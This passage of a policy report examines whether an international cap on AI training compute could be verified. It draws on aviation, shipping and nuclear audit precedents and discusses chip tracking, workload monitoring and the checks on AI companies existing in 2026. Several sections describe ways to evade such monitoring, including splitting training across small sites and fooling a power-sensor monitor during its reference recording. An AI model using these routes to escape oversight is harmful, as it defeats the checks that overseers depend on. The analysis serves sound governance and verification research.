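| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–88 | United States | Likely | Stated | Likely | – |
| Biological protocol, 1995–2001 | United States | Stated | Stated | – | Likely, including drug companies |
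| Bomb material, since 1993 | Pakistan; United States in 2004–09 | Stated by the United States | Stated by the United States | Stated by Pakistan | – |

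## How often have voluntary audits become mandatory in civil industries?

Of six well-known schemes in which governments volunteered for outside review, two became mandatory. The aviation scheme did so after about three years and the shipping scheme after about nine. The other four, which cover nuclear safety, nuclear security, public health and missile launch sites, are still voluntary after 10 to 43 years.

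These schemes are better evidence of whether voluntary audits become mandatory than the major weapons treaties are. The Chemical Weapons Convention required inspections from the start, and states that joined the NPT had to accept nuclear safeguards.

### Aviation: American inspectors came first

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights, and each government enforces them on its own airlines. A government that departs from a standard is supposed to tell ICAO. This self-reporting was level 1 on the 0-to-4 scale. Few governments did it, and ICAO's members had complained about the poor reporting as early as 1956. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009) explains that some governments lacked the expertise to know whether they complied.

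In January 1990 a Colombian airliner crashed on Long Island, New York. After this and other crashes, American officials began to ask how well foreign governments supervised their airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration tried out visits to 12 countries and made the programme permanent in August 1992 (FAA 2016). The agency had no power over foreign governments, but their airlines needed American permits. A bad rating could block a new airline's permit or stop an existing airline from expanding its flights (Detra 2006). The agency began publishing the ratings in 1994. In 1996 European governments began inspecting foreign aircraft on the ground.

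Many countries agreed with the standards but disliked having the United States enforce them. ICAO's governing council therefore approved a voluntary alternative in June 1995, and the program began in March 1996. A government could ask an ICAO team to assess how it licensed pilots and supervised airlines and aircraft maintenance. Donor countries paid most of the cost. The full report stayed confidential, and other states received only a summary.

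By the end of June 1998, 86 of ICAO's 185 members had asked for an assessment and 62 had received one, according to ICAO's *32nd Session of the Assembly* (1998):

86 ÷ 185 ≈ 46% asked

62 ÷ 185 ≈ 34% assessed

Requests had nearly dried up by then. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council* gives 80 at the end of 1997, so only six more arrived in the next six months. (Some governments may have been waiting for the mandatory scheme, which was already on its way.)

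The decisive step came in November 1997, when aviation chiefs from 147 member states met in Montreal to discuss safety and recommended regular, mandatory audits of every member. The first assessments had shown that many governments were failing to supervise their airlines properly despite good intentions. ICAO's full membership agreed to the audits without a vote on 2 October 1998. In January 1999 the mandatory programme replaced the voluntary one, which had run for two years and ten months.

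At least 99 ICAO members had not volunteered for audits by that summer, but none of them blocked the change to mandatory audits. The alternative was more inspection by the United States and the European Commission. A Commission regulator told FlightGlobal, "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role." The United States and the Commission still kept their own checks.

### What "mandatory" means at ICAO

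ICAO still cannot audit a country without its consent. Senegal's representative asked in 1997 whether compulsory audits would violate national sovereignty, and ICAO's lawyers advised that each state would have to agree. Every government therefore signs a memorandum before its audit. A government could refuse, but Huang points out that other countries might then treat it as unsafe.

Publicity is the other source of pressure. ICAO gained the right to publish results after six months if safety problems remained. Assad Kotaite, the president of its council, told Learmount of Flight International that fear of exposure would make the audits effective. The audits are probably a weak level 3 on the 0-to-4 scale.

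Making audits mandatory greatly increased participation. In the first mandatory round, ICAO audited 181 of 188 members (96%), compared with about a third under the voluntary scheme. It missed seven, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, mainly because they were too dangerous to visit. The audits also seem to have improved safety oversight. On average, countries had not implemented 32.6% of its key elements at the first audit, and 17.5% by the follow-up visits. Those visits covered only 162 countries, so the two averages aren't perfectly comparable.

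Coverage stayed high afterwards, and by January 2025 ICAO had carried out audits or related checks in 187 member states (97%). Governments can still delay them, and ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* mentions ten activities postponed at governments' request.

Aviation security followed a similar path. ICAO had offered voluntary security evaluations since 1989 as part of an assistance programme, and 106 states had received one by mid-1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a conference of ministers called for mandatory security audits to begin in 2003. These go further than the original safety audits because the auditors also examine major airports. They are also more secret, since a list of weaknesses would be useful to terrorists. At first, other governments learned only which country and airports ICAO had visited, but in 2007 members agreed to share a little more.

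ICAO's universal audits still cover only safety and security. In 1998 it expected environmental audits, covering matters such as engine noise and emissions, to win enough support to become compulsory within five to ten years.

### Shipping took longer

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a state, which is responsible for enforcing safety and pollution rules on board. In 1999 a UN commission asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, for binding measures to make flag states do this properly. IMO's members began with a voluntary scheme instead.

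They also widened the audits to cover what governments do as coastal and port states, because some members objected that the plan concentrated on flag states. A country with busy ports but few ships of its own would then face auditors too. This probably made the scheme easier for countries with large ship registries to accept, much as the American offer to open civilian reactors had answered complaints from West Germany and Japan.

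IMO's *Historic background* counts 67 member states that accepted voluntary audits between September 2006 and December 2015, along with two associate members and five dependent territories. IMO had roughly 170 members at the time:

67 ÷ 170 ≈ 39%

More states were probably willing. IMO closed the list before the mandatory audits began because its staff were too busy preparing for them, and its *Progress report on the implementation of the Scheme* mentions 17 states that had volunteered earlier.

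IMO's council decided in July 2009 to make the audits mandatory, less than three years after the first one. That was about as fast as in aviation. But IMO put the obligation into its treaties, which meant amending eight conventions and protocols, while ICAO had relied on a resolution and separate memoranda. IMO planned to start mandatory audits in January 2015 but began them in January 2016, after a voluntary phase of nine years and four months.

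The stronger legal basis did not make the audits faster. By March 2023, after more than seven years, IMO had audited 100 of its 175 members (57%), according to PortNews' *100 audits completed under IMO Member State Audit Scheme* (2023). The pandemic accounts for part of the delay. The auditors examine maritime authorities, so the audits affect shipping companies mostly through their own governments, as they do with airlines.

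### Four schemes that stayed voluntary

The IAEA has sent teams of foreign specialists to review safety at nuclear power stations since 1983. Each team comes at a government's invitation, typically spends two to three weeks watching how the station operates, and then recommends improvements. Many of the stations belong to private companies. Most countries with nuclear power have hosted at least one visit.

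After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed checking one reactor in ten, chosen at random, over three years. Governments refused to give up control over invitations, and the action plan they adopted that September encouraged them to host visits but did not require them to.

A 2009 European Union law requires member states to invite an international review of their nuclear safety rules and regulators at least once every ten years. This made a voluntary practice mandatory, but only within the EU, and the reviews concern regulators more than power stations.

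The IAEA's security missions, which began in 1996, assess how well a country protects nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. About 60 countries have hosted one, including the United States and China. The reports are confidential unless the host decides otherwise.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its joint external evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had exposed weaknesses that governments' own reports had missed. Foreign experts and local officials together score a country's laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. More than 110 countries took part in roughly the first five years. In 2024, after the Covid pandemic, WHO's members amended the international health regulations but left the evaluations voluntary. The regulations require governments only to report on themselves every year.

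The fourth scheme is the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding agreement of November 2002 to limit the spread of ballistic missiles. Members promise to announce launches in advance and to publish yearly information about their missile and space programmes. They also agree to consider inviting foreign observers to space launch sites, and the host decides how much to show. More than 140 countries have joined, though China has not. Only a handful, including Japan and France, appear to have hosted observers.

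| Scheme | What outsiders review | States that volunteered | Length of voluntary phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | National aviation authorities | 86 of 185 | 2.8 years |
| Shipping | National maritime authorities | At least 67 of about 170 | 9.3 years |
| Nuclear safety | Power stations | Most states with nuclear power | 43 years so far |
| Nuclear security | Security rules and nuclear sites | About 60 of about 180 | 30 years so far |
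| Public health | National health systems | More than 110 of 196 | Over 10 years so far |
| Hague Code | Space launch sites | A handful of more than 140 | About 24 years so far |

High participation doesn't seem to lead to voluntary audits becoming mandatory. WHO's evaluations are still voluntary, even though they attracted a larger share of countries than the voluntary audits in aviation or shipping did.

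### The share and the delay

Two conversions among six schemes give:

2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

Counting the IAEA's safety and security missions as one scheme raises the share to 2 in 5, or 40%. Keeping those missions separate and adding aviation security as a separate scheme that became mandatory makes it 3 in 7, or 43%.

The median delay for the two conversions is simply the midpoint between them:

(2.8 + 9.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 6 years

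Adding aviation security, which took about 14 years, raises the median to 9.3 years. But both medians cover only the schemes that became mandatory. More than half of the six passed their tenth year without converting, so the median delay for the whole group is over ten years and may never be reached. A government starting a voluntary scheme today therefore can't expect a mandatory one in six years.

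Voluntary audits also don't seem more likely to become mandatory as schemes age. Both conversions in the group of six came within the scheme's first decade, and the other four schemes have run for a combined total of nearly 70 years past their first decades without converting. Aviation security is an exception, but it took the attacks of 2001 to make its audits mandatory.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Even if the six cases were a random sample, finding two that became mandatory would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The sample is also hand-picked, and aviation and shipping are familiar examples because their audits became mandatory. A voluntary scheme that attracted few countries and then ended would be easy to miss, so the true share is probably below 33%.

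### Why governments accept safety audits more easily

Every government gains when other countries' aircraft are safer, because its own citizens fly on them and live under their flight paths. A government that fails an audit also gains from fixing the problem, since its own passengers face the greatest danger. Kotaite told Warwick, another Flight International journalist, that governments were willing to follow the standards but lacked information, money or the necessary laws, and that ICAO could help with all three. The first three years of mandatory audits were expected to cost $5 million, or about $27,000 per member state.

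Shared benefits can't be the whole explanation, because safe reactors and early warning of epidemics benefit everyone too. In aviation and shipping, governments also have a practical way to put pressure on each other. A country can refuse to let a foreign airline land or can detain an unsafe ship in port, but it can't take similar action against a reactor in another country. Airlines and shipowners that need access to foreign markets have a reason to want their governments to pass their audits.

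A country also gains no advantage over others by regulating its airlines badly, but it can gain one by cheating on a limit. ICAO could find about a third of the key elements missing in its first audits, give governments time to improve, and still call the programme a success. An arms control treaty that began with a third of its requirements unmet might not survive.

Inspectors checking a limit also need to look for what a government most wants to hide, while ICAO's safety auditors mainly read regulations and licensing records and talk to officials who often want their help. The Hague Code is the only one of the six schemes that deals directly with a military capability, and it has led to the fewest visits. Neither of the schemes that became mandatory involved a limit on what a state could build, so the 33% rate is better evidence about future audits of AI companies' safety practices than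 about inspections to enforce a compute cap.

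## Does AI compute resemble the technologies that states let others inspect?

AI compute resembles nuclear technology in how companies make it and biotechnology in how people use it. A handful of companies supply the advanced chips, and the largest data centres are easy to spot, so inspectors could count both. But nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing, and the same chips can serve hospitals, banks and armies.

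### How much an inspector may see

Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal to limit weapons must let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating in time to respond, but not so much that it would gain more from using what it learned, in an attack or an arms race, than from keeping the deal.

They set this out in a mathematical model of two states. One can try to build a weapon in secret, which costs money and may fail. The other watches for signs of this and can respond by attacking, building weapons of its own or imposing sanctions. Suppose a 60% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating. There are then three possibilities:

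- Satellites and spies already give a 60% chance, so the two states can agree without inspectors.
- Satellites and spies give only 30%, but the host can safely admit enough inspectors to raise this to 60%, so the two can agree on inspections.
- Anything above 50% would expose the host to attack, so no deal is possible.

In the model, distrust alone could never prevent a deal if inspectors learned only whether the host was complying. However tempting it was to cheat, the host could allow as much inspection as the deal required at no risk to itself. On this view, the secrets inside American and Chinese data centres are a bigger obstacle to a compute cap than the bad relations between the two governments.

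Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. One is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the security office that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. It had reason to fear inspections because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

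Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of land and air forces, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused because it feared that France would stop relying on British protection if inspectors reported how low Britain's stocks of war material were. A British minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on large warships did not raise this problem because governments could check them without inspectors.

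A CIA report described the trade-off as early as 1951. Some Cold War arms control talks failed, such as the 1964 talks on a missile freeze, and others succeeded, such as those that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Before that treaty, the United States narrowed its inspection demands, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. They then saw inspections as embarrassing but no longer dangerous.

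The Iraqi evidence is the most convincing, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger in private. A government's public complaints about spying are weaker evidence, since it may be making them simply because it wants the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be easier between open societies, which can observe each other without inspectors. By that reasoning, a deal with China would be harder, because the United States would need more inspections there than in a more open country, and China would have more to lose from allowing them.

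### Twenty-four technologies in four groups

Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to judge which technologies make the trade-off severe. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. States need more inspection when the uses are hard to distinguish. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the integration, the more unrelated secrets each inspection reveals.

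They apply the two measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time and are counted more than once, which makes 29 episodes. Space technology, for example, began with a few specialised satellites and later spread through armies and commerce.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
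| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on 3, with inspections for 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections |

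Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" and expect AI to belong there. Signs of military use would be hidden in a system's code, and an inspector who read the code might learn about other weapons or commercial products. They suggest that governments try to restrict what states do with AI instead of what they possess.

The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are small. Among the 16 technologies that are widely used but easy to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe count seven instances of restricted inspections. If each is a separate episode, then 10 of the 29 episodes had inspections, and none of those was in the dead zone. Five episodes picked at random would also miss all ten about one time in ten:

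(19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ≈ 10%

Industry uses chemical technology widely, but armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, and governments agreed to inspections of private plants. Wide civilian use therefore does not by itself rule out inspections. Wide military use may matter more, because governments protect their armed forces first.

None of the 29 episodes is about compute. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that can only be components of a weapon, such as the microprocessor. They say that most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone and that no agreement limits them. But they add that states would have gained little by limiting them, so the lack of agreements doesn't show that inspections were the problem. Their conclusion about AI is a prediction from their theory, and it concerns military software more than the chips that run it.

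### Why chips may be easier than software

The supply of advanced chips is unusually concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore watch a few dozen factories instead of thousands.

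It would also start with some useful public data. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them:

15.7 ÷ 20.2 ≈ 78%

It had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It attributed to China about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner.

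If nobody may train a model above a certain size, inspectors also don't have to decide whether a model is for medicine or for war, a distinction that Vaynman and Volpe find very difficult to make. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote, where they suggest that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell military ones from civilian ones. They add that such a deal would fail if the civilian economy valued the vehicles too highly, and that their theoretical model doesn't cover it.

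A compute cap would be less drastic because companies could still train smaller models and use existing ones. But inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from the chips' other uses, especially inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

### Finding the chips

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They may miss smaller ones. Whether this matters depends on the cap. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden site would reach the cap in roughly these times:

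| Hidden chips | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

A site that satellites might miss would take years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Governments could check that cap largely by themselves, as navies once did with battleships. The November 2025 draft agreement sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could reach in little more than a day, so satellites would be far from enough.

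Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips and not relying on a search for secret buildings. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Governments declare where their chips are, and inspectors visit to count them.
2. Inspectors compare the totals with what manufacturers have produced and sold.
3. They register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site.
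4. Security cameras show whether anyone takes chips away.

Future chips could help if their location could be checked remotely. A server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

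The hardest part is the initial count. If it missed 1% of the world's chips, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for 200 hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable first, while tracking new chips and controlling declared sites remain feasible. Their analysis excludes ordinary gaming chips, so their conclusion may be too optimistic for a low cap.

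### Checking what the chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors would do something like the accounting that the IAEA does for plutonium:

unexplained compute = chip-hours available − chip-hours of confirmed work

A run at the draft's cap needs:

10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 278,000 chip-hours

A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run would use about 0.4% of them. If inspectors could account for 99% of the site's work, 720,000 chip-hours would still be unexplained, enough for two such runs. At a cap of 10^26, a forbidden run would use 39% of the month's chip-hours and would be much harder to hide.

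Inspectors also need a way to confirm that the operator's records are true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they run.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with the declared job.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals, while inspectors rerun samples of the declared work.

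The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually verify compliance largely by itself, so a cheat would have to evade them all. But their findings cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, not a run that finishes in a day or uses a few dozen chips.

Inspectors could rerun a sample of the training only if the developer saved copies of the model along the way. They could then pick one copy, repeat the calculations that led to the next, and check whether the results match. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, and a developer who didn't know which part inspectors would choose would have to keep honest records throughout.

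Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method that doesn't require access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. A finished model could still send text to its users, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Owners would lose some flexibility, and the method would work less well if developers learned to train with less communication.

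### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Rerunning a job normally requires the company's model, training data and code, which may be its most valuable property. One proposed solution is a small computing cluster that both governments have examined and can guard together. It would rerun the sample and show inspectors only whether the results matched. This resembles the Trilateral Initiative's "information barrier" for warhead plutonium.

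Each side would have to trust the equipment, though. China might suspect that security features in American-designed chips also sent information to Washington, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. A neutral organisation would help only if neither side could infiltrate it, and the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq shows why China might doubt that the United States could be kept out.

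Some designs would let an authority slow down or disable chips remotely. That would help enforce a cap, but countries that import chips would be giving foreigners power over part of their economy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that better engineering cannot remove this objection.

### What was still unproven in 2026

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The situation had not fundamentally changed by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Software could identify AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Three of the mechanisms a treaty would need most still required research: chips that count their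 own operations, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in off-switches.

One paper cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started in 2026, they would be in wide use between 2031 and 2034. The paper also estimates that chip manufacturing might stay concentrated enough to impose such features until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, so the mechanisms could arrive after the best opportunity to require them has passed.

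Later work has made some progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but the design is only schematic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports an experiment that used a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and a program trained to recognize permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

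That is impressive for one chip in a laboratory, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, however, and a real system could compare chips before alerting anyone. Kimpson also shows that an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make their reference recording can make the monitor ineffective without setting off an alarm.

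As a dependable fallback, inspectors can cut the power and check that it stays off, but owners would then earn nothing from their chips. So in 2026 inspectors could probably count the chips at a declared site and confirm that they were idle. No one had shown that inspectors could rule out a hidden run at a large site while it kept working and its secrets stayed protected.

### Spreading the work, or needing less of it

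Developers no longer have to put all their chips in one place. They have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Each job would have been right at the level where the draft agreement begins to require approval.

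This is a serious problem for any method that looks for large buildings. It matters less if every chip is already on a register, because inspectors can add up the work done at many sites, but that would require a much larger inspectorate. If a tenth of the world's chips were in groups of 100, there would be about 20,000 such groups. The IAEA, by comparison, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The draft agreement is meant to avoid the need for so many inspectors by moving most small clusters into larger, monitored sites.

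Better algorithms are harder to deal with. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP would, after three years, take:

10^27 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could do that in 43 days instead of three years. The cap would have to fall to keep the same effect, and governments would need to find ever smaller sites. Nuclear inspectors don't face a comparable problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hasn't fallen threefold every year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes so fast that its rules would have to be revised continuously.

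AI might also keep getting more capable even if a limit on training held, because developers can improve a model without a large new training run. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and a model can perform better if it uses more compute on each answer. A developer could even train a large model in secret, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays under the cap.

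### General-purpose machines and military sites

A single cloud data centre may run work for many customers, so an inspector there could be close to the secrets of many organisations that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Managed access helped chemical plants with a milder version of this problem, but it works less well when permitted and forbidden activities use the same machines. Inspections of data centres would therefore depend heavily on instruments that give a yes-or-no answer.

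Another risk is that inspectors could leave to work for a company they had inspected, or for one of its competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would give the people best able to recognise a hidden training run strong reasons to leave.

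Military data centres are probably the hardest case. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They think this was sensible because visits to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. The gap was tolerable for uranium because Iran could not build a bomb without material that inspectors were monitoring elsewhere.

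A similar exemption would be much more dangerous under a compute cap, because a military site with 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days without anything further from outside. Inspectors might count the chips and measure their power use without learning what they were used for. But these checks would show compliance only if the site had too few chips, or connections too slow, for a large run. Neither the American nor the Chinese armed forces would readily accept such a limit.

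### Compute beside nuclear, chemical and biological technology

Whether AI compute is more like nuclear technology or biology depends largely on how high the cap is. Breaking a very high cap takes a big site and a long time, so inspectors would have a limited number of places to watch, as with nuclear technology. A low cap could be broken in an ordinary building, as with forbidden work in biology, where governments have never agreed on routine inspections. The draft's cap of 10^24 is closer to the biology case unless inspectors already know where nearly every chip is. Efficiency gains also move any fixed cap closer to the biology case.

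| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military from civilian use | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard, but a cap on size avoids the question |
| Integration | Low | Low in armed forces, high in industry | High since the 1950s | High in the economy, growing in armed forces |
| Places to watch | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | About 5,000 inspectable plants | Many laboratories and vaccine plants | Few chip factories, but an unknown number of small clusters |
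| What inspectors can count | Material, by weight | Chemicals, by weight | Very little, because germs multiply | Chips now, operations only with new tools |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | More than 1 tonne of the most dangerous chemicals | A few living cells | 278,000 chip-hours at a cap of 10^24 |
| How quickly limits go out of date | Slowly | Slowly | Faster, as methods improve | Perhaps threefold a year |
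| Routine international inspections | Yes, with weaker duties for nuclear-armed states | Yes, including private industry | No | No |

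## What checks on AI have governments and companies accepted so far?

As of December 2026, no government has agreed to let another inspect its AI compute. Existing checks mostly cover finished models and companies' safety procedures. Most happen because a company invites outsiders in or because a public authority regulates companies in its own market.

The table rates these checks on the 0-to-4 scale. That scale describes what states accept, so the ratings for companies are only analogies.

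| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | Binding? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | US and UK government institutes | Models that companies submit | No | 2 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the company admits | Work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | 2, if the companies follow through |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | Companies' internal controls | No | 2 at most |
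| EU AI Act | European Commission | Models on the EU market | Yes | 1 normally, up to 3 in an investigation |
| Illinois audit law | Outside auditors | Developers' safety practices | Yes | Up to 3 |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | Nothing | No | 0 |
| US rule on data centres abroad | Chip exporters and the US Commerce Department | Who rents the chips | Yes | 1 |

### What companies have volunteered

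Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, test AI models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The two bodies jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release that October and published the results in November. It was unusual for British officials to examine an American company's technology. But the company can stop supplying its models, and the testers learn little about the chips used to train them.

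Making such tests compulsory might change less than it seems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal to make CAISI evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on how well CAISI was staffed. The institute also doubts that officials would quickly agree on what counts as a "critical safety incident". Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled a similar definition.

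On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay inside a company could learn much more than testers who receive a finished model. They would be on site, like the American inspectors who lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory. But a treaty set out what those inspectors could do, while Anthropic and OpenAI can decide what their evaluators see and whether they stay.

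The White House Accord, also non-binding, followed 17 days later. The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking how much compute it uses.

Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was only 17%. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score low. The 53% average therefore means that outsiders could confirm only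 about half of what the companies had promised, not that a company has a 53% chance of keeping its next promise.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power over AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and document the model's risks. These requirements are self-reporting, or level 1.

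If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced any such evaluation.

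The Commission can use this power on an American or Chinese company that offers a model in Europe. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine and possibly the loss of the European market. American aviation officials had similar leverage over foreign governments in the 1990s. However, the AI Act does not cover military systems, and it gives the Commission no general right to count chips in another country.

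Most of the binding AI rules in the United States are state laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. These audits could reach level 3 for safety practices if the auditors, rather than the company, decide what to examine. No developer appears to have published an audit under the Illinois law yet. The law could face a federal challenge, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.

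China also checks its own companies. A developer must register a chatbot with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) groups the Chinese, American and European rules together because all rely partly on developers' reports, and warns that such reports cannot replace outside verification.

These laws could still make an international agreement easier to carry out. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an agreement would need national laws to cover private sites, and a government that already audits AI companies would have less to set up. But domestic audits reassure a foreign rival only if it trusts the government that ordered them.

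### A dialogue without inspections

The United States and China reached one agreement on AI before 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to check compliance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on the agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

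The current talks grew out of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first session took place in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This link to trade talks may make the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes.

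At that session, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, were excluded.

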